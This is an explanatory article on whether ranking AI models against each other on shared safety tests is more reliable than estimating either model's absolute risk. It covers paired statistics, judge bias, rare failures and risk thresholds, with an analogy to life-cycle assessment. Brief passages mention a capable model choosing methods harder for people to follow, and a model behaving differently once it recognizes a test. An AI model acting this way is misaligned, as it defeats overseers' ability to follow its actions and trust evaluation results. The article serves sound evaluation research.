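# Comparative and absolute evaluation of AI models: whether ranking two systems on the same tests is more reliable than estimating the risk of either

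## What a comparative and an absolute evaluation each claim

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for behaviour that could cause harm, such as helping someone plan a fraud or deepening a lonely child's dependence on a chatbot. An evaluator can make a *comparative claim* about which of two models is safer, such as "A fails more often than B", or an *absolute claim* about one model's failure rate or risk, such as "A fails on 4% of these requests". Practitioners of life-cycle assessment, a method for ranking products by environmental impact, favour comparative claims. Whether AI evaluators should do the same is disputed.

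### How evaluators test a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes a response to a piece of text called a prompt. Evaluators test a model with a *test suite*, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. A *judge* decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, but when there are thousands of responses, it is often another language model working from written criteria. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check such a judge against human verdicts on a sample. The *score* summarizes the verdicts, usually as the share of responses that failed.

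*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models in this way on early signs of danger to children. It has 500 prompts, some written as a child who has grown attached to a chatbot and others as someone who wants help manipulating a child. Three language models rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (explicit help with harming a child), and a cut-off on that scale separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. The share of unacceptable responses ranged from 2% for the best model to 58% for the worst. People differ on what counts as unacceptable, and two parents who rated the same sample of responses agreed on 78% of them.

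### Order, difference and ratio

Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts, all of them requests a safe assistant should refuse, and that their true failure rates are 4% and 2%. These are the rates that a judge who never errs would find across the whole population of prompts from which the 1,000 came. No real evaluator knows these rates, but fixing them in advance lets us see how close each kind of evaluation comes.

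"A is worse than B" may mean that A fails more often (the *order*), that A's failure rate is higher by some amount, such as two percentage points (the *difference*), or that A fails some multiple as often, such as twice (the *ratio*). The difference or the ratio implies the order, but the order doesn't imply the size of either. Two pairs of models can also have the same difference but very different ratios, or the same ratio but very different differences.

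| True failure rates | Order | Difference | Ratio | Extra failures per million such requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | A worse | 2 points | 2 | 20,000 |
| 40% and 38% | A worse | 2 points | 1.05 | 20,000 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | A worse | 0.02 points | 2 | 200 |

"Twice as many failures" can describe a serious gap or a trivial one. To turn the ratio into a number of failures, an evaluator needs to know how often at least one of the models fails, which is an absolute claim.

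One widely known benchmark (a published test suite that many evaluators share) mixes the two kinds of claim in a single grading scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve kinds of hazard. Most of its grades are based on a ratio. The evaluator divides a system's share of violating responses by that of a reference system, which comes from the best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". If the reference failed on 2% of prompts, B, which also failed on 2%, would get a "Good", and A, which failed on 4%, would get a "Fair". The grades would be the same if the reference and B each failed on 20% and A on 40%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade indicates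 risk no higher than the reference's, "not that it is risk free". The top grade, "Excellent", requires violations in at most 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference does, and both A and B are well above that limit.

### Random and systematic error

A score is an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to estimate is called the *estimand*. Evaluators often don't state it. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. For A and B, the estimand is the failure rate over the wider population.

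*Random error* varies from sample to sample and shrinks as the evaluator runs more tasks. A might score 3.5% on one draw of 1,000 prompts and 4.6% on the next, partly because the prompts differ and partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for pass/fail results. With a failure rate p and n independent prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

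√(p(1 − p)/n).

If A scores exactly 4% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%. For B at 2%, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The two-point difference has a standard error of 0.76 points, even if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same prompts, and its interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The interval for the ratio, by the standard approximation, runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. A thousand prompts are thus enough to show that A is worse than B at the usual 95% standard, but not whether it is slightly worse or more than three times as bad. A hundred times as many prompts would cut the standard errors to a tenth.

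*Systematic error*, or bias, pushes results in the same direction each time, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. The judge can be a large source of bias. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the share of the same responses counted as unsafe ranged from 12% to 97% across five scoring procedures. The choice of prompts can also introduce bias. If real wrongdoers disguise what they want, a test suite of crude, obvious requests will make a model look safer than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that confidence intervals and significance tests account only for sampling variation. A biased score can therefore have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong.

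In a comparison, *shared error* affects both systems' results in the same way, while *differential error* affects one system's results more than the other's. If a faulty test suite raised both A's and B's scores by one point, the difference would still be two points, though the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.7. If it raised only B's score by one point, the difference would fall to one point.

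### Why a score is not a risk

Even a score free of all error would be a failure rate on a set of prompts. Risk concerns harm, and a simple formula shows what lies between them:

**expected harm = number of uses × failure rate in use × severity**

Severity here means the average harm per failure. A test suite informs only the middle factor, the failure rate, and does so indirectly, because it measures the rate on selected prompts while the formula uses the rate on requests that people actually send. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally in its explainer on safety evaluations that many of the metrics in such evaluations are proxies for the risk in question.

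If one real request in a hundred resembles the prompts in the suite, and A and B never fail on the others, then in a million uses of each model A fails 400 times and B 200 times. The ratio is still 2, but the difference in failure rates has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.02. If B is then used three times as often as A, it fails 600 times to A's 400, and if the failures are equally severe, B does more harm despite its better score.

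*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a real benchmark result to estimate a hypothetical platform's annual liability for copyright infringement. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the time on the copyright portion of one benchmark. The paper assumes a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year, about 1% of which are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards. That makes 36,000 attempts and about 216 failures. If 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, the platform can expect about 0.4 claims a year, at average damages of roughly $31,600, for an expected liability of around $10,000 a year. Of the five inputs, only the failure rate came from the benchmark; the rest came from usage data, legal records and rough approximation. The paper offers the result only as an order of magnitude, and a larger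 platform or higher damages would raise it a hundredfold or more.

Two models that score the same on a test can also differ in potential harm because one is used more. In scenarios about suicide attempts by American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell below an adequate standard 12.5% of the time. But they estimated the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5, mainly because they expected it to receive about twenty times as many such conversations. These estimates depend heavily on assumed market shares and do not count actual injuries, but the same arithmetic would apply to any two products with such unequal use.

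Evaluators leave out severity more often than any other factor. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguished degrees of harm. CAREBench measures how often a model responds unacceptably, not how bad the response is. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded factual errors from 0 to 4, where a 4 is a confident fabrication, and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions. On the curves Wang fitted to the more serious errors, errors became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity for Ministral but only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek, so a larger share of DeepSeek's serious errors were grave. The exact slopes are fragile, since a coarser severity scale largely changed the ranking of models by slope, and factual errors are not safety failures, but the comparison shows that equal failure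 rates do not guarantee equal severity.

A model's failure rate is harder to estimate when users can repeat a request, because most test suites put each prompt to a model only once or a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled answers to the same prompts repeatedly and found that models with comparable scores in shallow tests could have substantially different failure rates. A model may pass a one-shot test by refusing a dangerous request, then grant the same request on the tenth attempt.

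### Three decisions, three kinds of evidence

How much of the formula an evaluator has to fill in depends on the decision at hand.

A hospital that has decided to install either A or B for the same job will use the system the same number of times whichever it picks. If failures are also about equally severe, and the test suite resembles the hospital's own requests, the hospital can choose the safer system from the ranking alone. If B costs more, the hospital also needs the difference in failure rates, multiplied by the number of relevant requests, to see how many failures the extra money would prevent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement among the decisions that benchmark results can inform, but notes that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective.

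Choosing between a model and its update is also a comparison, and it is easier in one respect because the same people will send much the same requests to either version. But a lower failure total can hide new faults. Suppose A, the old version, fails on 40 of the 1,000 prompts and B, the update, fails on 20. The update may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 35 and caused 15 new ones. The developer therefore needs results for each prompt, from tests that treat both versions alike. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and the judge constant across models and versions. It allows more freedom in *elicitation*, the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out what a system can do, because wording that suits one model may understate another's abilities.

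When the decision is whether to release a model at all, the alternative may be no model, so the developer has to compare an estimate of expected harm with a limit or with the expected benefits, as some companies attempt in published risk reports. All three factors matter here, as do rare disasters that an average hides. The International Network's guide suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, though mean accuracy is enough for typical performance. B's 2% failure rate might be tolerable if the failures were rude remarks, but if they were working instructions for a nerve agent, failing half as often as A would not be a reason to release B.

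Evaluation researchers disagree about which kind of claim should take priority. Supporters of comparison hold that evaluators can tell which of two models is safer more reliably than they can tell how dangerous either one is. Supporters of absolute estimates hold that decisions about risk depend on its level, so evaluators must estimate it, even if only roughly. Supporters of validation, including Chouldechova and colleagues, hold that neither kind of claim deserves trust until evaluators have shown that the scores measure what they are supposed to.

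## The case for comparison

Life-cycle analysts can often tell which of two products does less environmental damage, even when their estimate for each product has a wide margin of error. Supporters of comparison expect the same to be true of AI evaluation. The statistical argument for this is fairly simple, and it also implies limits on when comparison helps.

### How analysts compare products

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental burden from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The analyst first compiles a life-cycle inventory, which lists every process involved, such as smelting aluminium or burning coal for electricity, with the resources it consumes and the emissions it causes. The analyst then converts the emissions into impacts. For a carbon footprint, for example, a conversion factor expresses each kilogram of methane as an equivalent amount of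 carbon dioxide. Much of the data comes from shared databases. Ecoinvent, one of the most widely used, held over 14,000 processes by 2018 (Qin and Suh, 2018, *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions*).

Nearly every number in the calculation is uncertain. Analysts may use measurements from a few power stations to represent a whole country's, and they choose different rules for dividing a factory's emissions among its products. Two careful studies of the same product can therefore produce very different totals. But the people who commission these studies seldom need the total. A manufacturer wants to know whether a redesign is better, and a purchasing department wants to know which supplier to pick. Heijungs (2021), in *Selecting the best product alternative in a sea of uncertainty*, observes that the international standard for the method, ISO 14044, uses "compare"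 and related words 44 times but doesn't explain how to make a comparison.

Analysts do agree that the two products must serve the same function, so they compare the amount of each needed for a stated service. If one lamp lasts 10,000 hours and another 1,000, the analyst compares one of the first with ten of the second. Qin and Suh mention PET, a common plastic, and stainless steel, which can both be made into a tumbler. The useful comparison is between two tumblers, since a kilogram of plastic and a kilogram of steel don't do the same job.

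### Two cars and one exchange rate

A ranking can be certain even when both estimates are uncertain. For example, a European buyer is choosing between a car priced at $45,000 and another at $50,000, but doesn't know what the exchange rate will be on the day of purchase. A dollar could cost anything from €0.80 to €1.20, so the first car could cost between €36,000 and €54,000, and the second between €40,000 and €60,000. Although these ranges mostly overlap, the first car is certain to be cheaper because the same exchange rate will apply to both.

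| Euros per dollar | First car | Second car | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | €36,000 | €40,000 | €4,000 | 1.11 |
| 1.00 | €45,000 | €50,000 | €5,000 | 1.11 |
| 1.20 | €54,000 | €60,000 | €6,000 | 1.11 |

The order is certain and the ratio is exact, but the difference in euros is as uncertain as the prices, by 20% either way, because the exchange rate multiplies both prices. If the exchange rate were known but both cars carried the same unknown registration fee, the difference would be exact and the ratio uncertain. When two estimates share an error, which comparisons are reliable depends on how the error enters the calculation.

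Errors specific to one car don't cancel. If each dollar price could be off by $2,000, the order would still hold, because the first car would cost at most $47,000 and the second at least $48,000. If each could be off by $3,000, the order could reverse. A buyer with €42,000 also can't tell from the comparison whether he can afford either car. He can if a dollar is worth €0.80, but not if it is worth €1.00.

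The general rule is a standard formula for the variance of a difference, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

**Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)**

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high or low at the same time and zero when they are unrelated. Suppose the 20% uncertainty in the exchange rate is a standard deviation. The standard deviations of the two euro prices are then €9,000 and €10,000, and because the same rate drives both, their covariance is 9,000 × 10,000, or 90 million. In millions, the formula gives 81 + 100 − 180 = 1, so the standard deviation of the gap is only €1,000. If each car had its own unrelated exchange rate, the covariance would be zero and the standard deviation about €13,500, nearly three times the gap.

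The formula also shows that a comparison can be less precise than either of the estimates behind it. If A and B are equally uncertain and uncorrelated, the gap between them is about 41% more uncertain than either one alone. If they are equally uncertain but correlated, the gap is more precise than either one only when the correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, exceeds 0.5.

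### One draw for both products

Two products may share thousands of uncertain inputs. Analysts usually handle them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for every input, calculates the footprint, and repeats a thousand times or more. In *dependent sampling*, each run uses the same value of each shared input for both products, whereas independent sampling draws a separate value for each product.

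Suppose two lamps give the same light, but one uses 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity and the other 10, on a grid that emits between 200 and 600 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Sampling the grid's emissions separately for each lamp might draw 200 grams for the first and 600 for the second. The first lamp would then emit 2.4 kilograms and the second 6, so the more efficient lamp would look far worse. If each run instead uses a single draw for both lamps, since they share a grid, the more efficient lamp emits less every time.

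Von Brömssen and Röös (2020), in *Why statistical testing and confidence intervals should not be used*, simulated two products that shared one uncertain input. Product B had the higher emissions in 84% of 2,000 runs when the input was drawn separately for each product, and in 99% when both products used the same draws. The spread of each product's results hardly changed. In an example from Heijungs, two products score about 50 and 60 on average, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 16 if the analyst treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but only about 5 if the analyst subtracts one from the other run by run.

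Some inputs apply to only one of the two things being compared. An analyst who compares electricity from fossil fuel with electricity from biomass may use the same figures for the grid that delivers both, but only biomass requires an estimate of the carbon that the growing plants absorbed. An error in that estimate changes only the biomass footprint, so the comparison contains the full error.

An analyst can also treat inputs as shared when they aren't. Qin and Suh point out that a single database entry often averages several factories, and that two products' inputs may come from different ones. Drawing values separately for each product could then be more accurate. Von Brömssen and Röös warn that pairing inputs just to remove variability would severely underestimate the uncertainty. The reliability of a confident ranking therefore depends on how well the analyst judges what the products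 have in common.

### The dispute over ignoring what products share

Life-cycle researchers accept this reasoning but have argued over how much it matters in practice. The argument began with computing time, because a thousand dependent runs of the ecoinvent database took about a day on a personal computer. To spare other analysts this work, Qin and Suh simulated the whole database once and published an uncertainty for each process. In one example, this cut the computing time from 1,000 minutes to 15 seconds. But the published uncertainties don't show how two products' results move together, so an analyst who uses them to compare products has to draw from each range separately.

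Heijungs, Henriksson and Guinée raised the objection in 2017 in *Pre-calculated LCI systems with uncertainties cannot be used in comparative LCA*, where LCI stands for life-cycle inventory. They likened dependent sampling to the paired tests researchers use to check whether a therapy works. They wrote that separate draws would lead to a "large overestimation" of the uncertainty in comparisons.

In *Pre-calculated LCIs with uncertainties revisited*, Suh and Qin (2017) agreed that comparisons need dependent sampling but said their critics had given no evidence of a large overestimation. They tested 100 processes on 1,869 kinds of emission and resource use. Ignoring the dependence changed the estimated spread by only 6.9% on average, and made it too small rather than too large.

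That result doesn't really answer the objection, because the test looked at single products with two ingredients that rely on a common supplier. An analyst adds the footprints of two ingredients, and in a sum the covariance term has a plus sign:

**Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2Cov(A, B)**

Ignoring a positive covariance therefore makes a total look more certain than it is, which is the effect Suh and Qin had measured. It also makes the difference between two values look less certain than it is, which worried Heijungs and his colleagues.

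The 2018 study by Qin and Suh did test comparisons. They drew 10,000 random pairs of processes and compared each pair on one emission or resource, running 1,000 simulations with the dependence and 1,000 without it. They called one process better if it had the lower value in at least 90% of runs. Ignoring the dependence changed a clear verdict to an inconclusive one, or an inconclusive one to a clear one, for 5.3% of the pairs. The figure was 10.5% for 10,000 pairs of processes that produce electricity, which have more suppliers in common. None of the 20,000 pairs switched from a clear verdict for one process to a clear verdict for the other.

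The absence of reversals supports ignoring the dependence less than it seems to. Ignoring it mainly widens the spread of the difference and barely moves the centre, so this shortcut can miss a real winner but will rarely pick the wrong one. Many of the random pairs also probably differed so much that any method would have found the better process. Qin and Suh advise against the shortcut when a company wants to claim a narrow advantage over a competitor, and comparisons between leading AI models are often this close.

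### Why more simulation runs don't make a ranking surer

Dependent sampling prevents an analyst from adding spurious noise, but it can't make up for poor data, which can look good after a large number of runs.

Heijungs (2019), in *On the number of Monte Carlo runs in comparative probabilistic LCA*, compared two imaginary products that were identical by design. He drew 16 measurements of each, and a significance test correctly found no sign of a difference. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, was 0.67. He then put the two measured averages into a simulation, as analysts commonly do, and ran it 100,000 times. This time the p-value was around 10⁻¹⁶. The averages of two small samples nearly always differ a little by chance. The simulation treated the two averages as exact, so 100,000 runs gave a very precise estimate of a difference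 that was due to chance.

Heijungs suggested that analysts should run a simulation no more times than they have measurements behind its inputs. Von Brömssen and Röös reject that remedy too. A simulation only reworks what the analyst put into it, so in their view its runs are not independent observations, and no number of them makes a significance test valid. There is also little point in testing whether two different products have exactly the same average impact, since the analyst already knows they don't. With enough runs, the test will always find a difference, however small. They suggest counting how often one product beats the other, because that share doesn't rise automatically with the number of runs. Heijungs discusses the same kind of count but notes that a product can win almost every run by a trivial amount.

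AI evaluators are in a better position because each new prompt they give a model produces a new observation of a real system, so they can legitimately use significance tests. But an evaluator who repeats the same prompts gets more answers but no more prompts, and can make a mistake much like the one Heijungs describes.

### Two assistants on the same prompts

Two AI models tend to fail on the same prompts. Both are more likely to fail on a cleverly disguised request than on a crude one, so a test suite that happens to contain many disguised requests will raise both failure rates. A *paired evaluation* accounts for this shared effect by giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference between their results on each task.

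Suppose that in one test, assistant A fails on 40 of the 1,000 prompts and assistant B fails on 20. These totals don't show how many prompts both fail on. If both fail on 15, then A alone fails on 25 and B alone on 5.

| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| A passes | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

On 970 prompts the two assistants had the same result, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30. If a is the share of prompts on which only A fails, and b the share on which only B fails, the standard error of the gap is

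√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n) = √((0.025 + 0.005 − 0.0004)/1,000),

or 0.54 percentage points. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives 0.76. The 95% confidence interval for the two-point gap shrinks from 0.5–3.5 points to 0.9–3.1. To get the same precision without pairing, the evaluator would need nearly 2,000 prompts for each assistant.

Pairing helps more when the two assistants fail on more of the same prompts. If A had also failed on every prompt that B failed on, the standard error would be 0.44 points. If they had never failed on the same prompt, it would be 0.77, slightly worse than the unpaired figure. Two models with similar training data and safety methods are likely to share many failures, and a model and its update probably share even more.

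Even with pairing, the gap between A and B is known less precisely than B's failure rate, though more precisely than A's. Its standard error is 0.54 points, compared with 0.62 for A's rate and 0.44 for B's. Relative to its size, the gap is the least certain of the three. The correlation between the assistants' results is about 0.52, barely above the level at which comparison starts to help.

Evaluators can be very confident that A fails more often on prompts like these, though they can't tell whether the gap is one point or three. If the two assistants were equally prone to fail, each of the 30 prompts on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would come up about once in 3,000 tries. The hospital choosing between them at the same price only needs to know which one fails less often.

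All of this concerns random error from the choice of prompts and does not show that bias cancels. Suppose B had really failed on 40 prompts, the same number as A, but had worded half of those failures so politely that the judge passed them. The evaluator would record the same results and report the same two-point gap, with the same standard error of 0.54 points, even though the models failed equally often. Finding out whether a shared judge makes the same mistakes about both models requires studying the judge, because formulas for sampling error don't measure this. A small standard error also doesn't show that the order would hold on another test, although some researchers believe that rankings carry over better than scores do.

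Miller brought the paired calculation to a wide audience of AI evaluators in 2024. He called the gain in precision "free", since the evaluator has usually run both models on the same questions already. If two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and equal spread, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap. Miller also went further than the statistics require, writing that a model's score on a test "usually does not have any inherent meaning" and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. That is fair for many capability tests, where nobody knows what a score of 70% means in practice, but it is less obviously true of a failure rate on dangerous requests.

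In a fictional example from Miller, a model called Galleon has a statistically significant lead over its rival, Dreadnought, on the largest of three tests. Dreadnought leads by about three points on each of the other two, which makes it look like the better model, but neither of those leads is statistically significant.

One of Dreadnought's two wins disappears once evaluators account for how the test's questions are grouped. The 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Evaluators therefore have to count each group, or cluster, as fewer than ten independent questions. When Miller made this correction for real Anthropic models, the standard error of a single score nearly doubled on that test and tripled on another. The same applies to a safety suite that words each of a hundred dangerous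 requests in ten ways, which should count as fewer than a thousand independent prompts.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluator needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, with one answer per prompt, it comes to

n ≈ 7.85 × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. For A and B, V is 0.0296, so about 580 shared prompts would be enough to detect the two-point gap. Without pairing, each assistant would need about 1,140. But if failures were a hundred times rarer, with rates of 0.04% and 0.02% and the same pattern of overlap, even a paired test would need about 59,000 prompts. Comparison makes rare failures cheaper to study, but not cheap.

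### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Pairing reduces only the randomness that two models share. Each model's answers to the same prompt also vary, independently of the other model's. Wang (2025), at Meta, separated the two sources in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance.

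Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Wang calculated how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
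| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging removes most of the prediction noise, and pairing then removes most of the remaining data noise because similar models do poorly on the same questions. Either step alone helps little, but together they let an evaluator detect gaps about a third as large, or smaller.

Wang then compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many test suites. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap was usually about the same as that of a single model's score, so the example of A and B is fairly typical. The gap becomes more precise than the score when the evaluator averages repeated answers to each question. On HumanEval, averaging would reduce the standard error of the paired gap to 1 or 2 points, while the error of a single model's score would still be nearly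 3 points because the choice of questions still matters.

In most of these comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise, so the gain from averaging can be large. One case compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 real software problems. An unpaired analysis did not distinguish the runs. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged the results of five successive versions from each run, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

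Two shortcuts are risky. One is to count every repeated answer as a new observation. Asking a thousand prompts a hundred times each gives 100,000 answers but still covers only a thousand prompts, and Miller advises evaluators to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. The other is to lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. This makes the measurement steadier, but the evaluator is then testing a different system from the one people use. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature raises the model's expected score from 67% to 75%.

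Wang's data all come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and the pattern may differ for safety tests. A model that refuses almost every dangerous request but unpredictably complies with a few could have very little data noise and a lot of prediction noise. Evaluators would then gain little from pairing but a lot from repeating each request.

### Ranking more than two models

A published ranking usually covers many pairs of models. Four models make 6 pairs, and nine make 36. If an evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, some gaps will look significant by luck. If the six tests of four equally good models were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 26%. The tests overlap, because each model takes part in three of them, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a rate of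 19% in a simulation. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and it lowered the simulated rate to about 4%.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six older, small open models on 1,497 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 gaps between models, 5 were significant before correcting for multiple comparisons and 3 were significant afterward. Pairing didn't change the uncorrected count, although it cut the typical standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3. It had more effect on the test of whether the six models differed at all, lowering the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. In a second, equally defensible analysis of the same data, one of the 3 remaining gaps narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a corrected threshold of 0.0033.

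Even a large test can fail to distinguish models with close scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, reanalysed a 2024 table of nine models' scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 pairs. One of the three was first-placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

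Some of those three gaps might have passed a paired test, but Chandrahas couldn't run one because only each model's average was public. Like the pre-calculated uncertainties in life-cycle assessment, a table of averages doesn't show how two results vary together. Error bars around each average don't help, because the precision of a gap depends on which two models are compared. Two versions of one model may fail on almost the same prompts, so that a small gap between them is clear, while an equal gap between either version and a rival can't be distinguished from noise. Wang therefore recommends that test builders compare all pairs themselves and that leaderboards release the result for every question.

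The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the stricter the correction must be. A hospital that has already narrowed its choice to A and B, and looks only at their overall failure rates, makes one comparison and needs no correction. If it then compares them on each of twelve kinds of hazard, it makes twelve more comparisons. Even if the two assistants were equally safe on all twelve, there would be about a 46% chance of finding a significant difference on at least one, assuming independent tests at the 5% significance level.

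## The case for absolute estimates

A ranking was enough for the hospital choosing between A and B. A developer deciding whether to release a model at all needs an estimate of its risk, because even a completely reliable ranking can't show whether the safer model is safe enough to release.

### When the safer model is still too dangerous

Suppose a regulator allows a product to be sold if it causes no more than 10 serious injuries a year. If product A would cause 400 and product B 200, the regulator should reject both. If A would cause 4 and B 2, it can allow both, although A would still cause twice as many injuries as B.

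A developer that releases system B because it did better than system A still accepts whatever injuries B causes, without having estimated how many to expect.

A comparison can also mislead if it ranks models on only one component of risk. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning that it behaved most as its developers intended, but also judged that it posed the greatest alignment-related risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the company's account, gives three reasons. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, it tends to choose methods that are harder for people to follow, and its users have good reason to supervise it less. In April Anthropic rated the model's risk in both absolute and comparative terms, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

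### Thresholds, and how accurate an estimate has to be

A *risk threshold* is a level of risk, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator commits to act, for instance by restricting a model or halting its development. The regulator's limit of 10 injuries is an example. Nobody has the data to estimate harm that precisely for catastrophes that have never happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a coarser proposal, in which evaluators assign a possible harm to one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and to one of nine likelihood levels, each with a defined range of odds. Together, the two levels place the harm in one of ten risk categories.

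The closer an estimate is to the threshold, the more accurate it has to be. If the limit is 10 injuries a year, an estimate of 0.1 is good enough even if the true figure could be 50 times as high, but an estimate of 9 isn't good enough if it could be off by 20%.

Anthropic faced both situations at once in 2026. Its safety rules include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, reached when automation has doubled the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company calling this a "potential early warning". The company most fears a self-reinforcing process that multiplies the effective scale of AI development at least a thousandfold within a year.

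The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

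These two conclusions are compatible because the feared outcome is so far beyond a doubling that a rough estimate can support a rating of "low", even though nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Outsiders have little chance of checking either conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

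Anthropic also uses a test score as a yardstick. CoBench, as Mowshowitz describes it, tests whether a model can diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5, scored 62.8%. The size of that margin depends on the 85% figure, which is unconfirmed because no model has yet replaced the staff.

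A threshold also constrains a developer only if the developer leaves it in place. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in its August report, one for research automation and one for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the first change acceptable but worried that the second had narrowed the threshold to a single route to harm. He expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

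### Failures too rare to observe

For the gravest harms, an acceptable failure rate may be one in a million or less, and a test of ordinary size can't show that a model meets it. Suppose B answers 1,000 representative prompts without a single failure. A model with failure rate p gets through n independent prompts without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

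**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

For 1,000 prompts that is about 0.3%. If people then use B 10 million times, a perfect test score is compatible with 30,000 failures.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

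A single failure in 3 million prompts would raise the last figure from 10 to about 16. All of these limits also depend on the prompts resembling real use and on the model behaving as it would outside a test, which it may not do if it recognizes the test.

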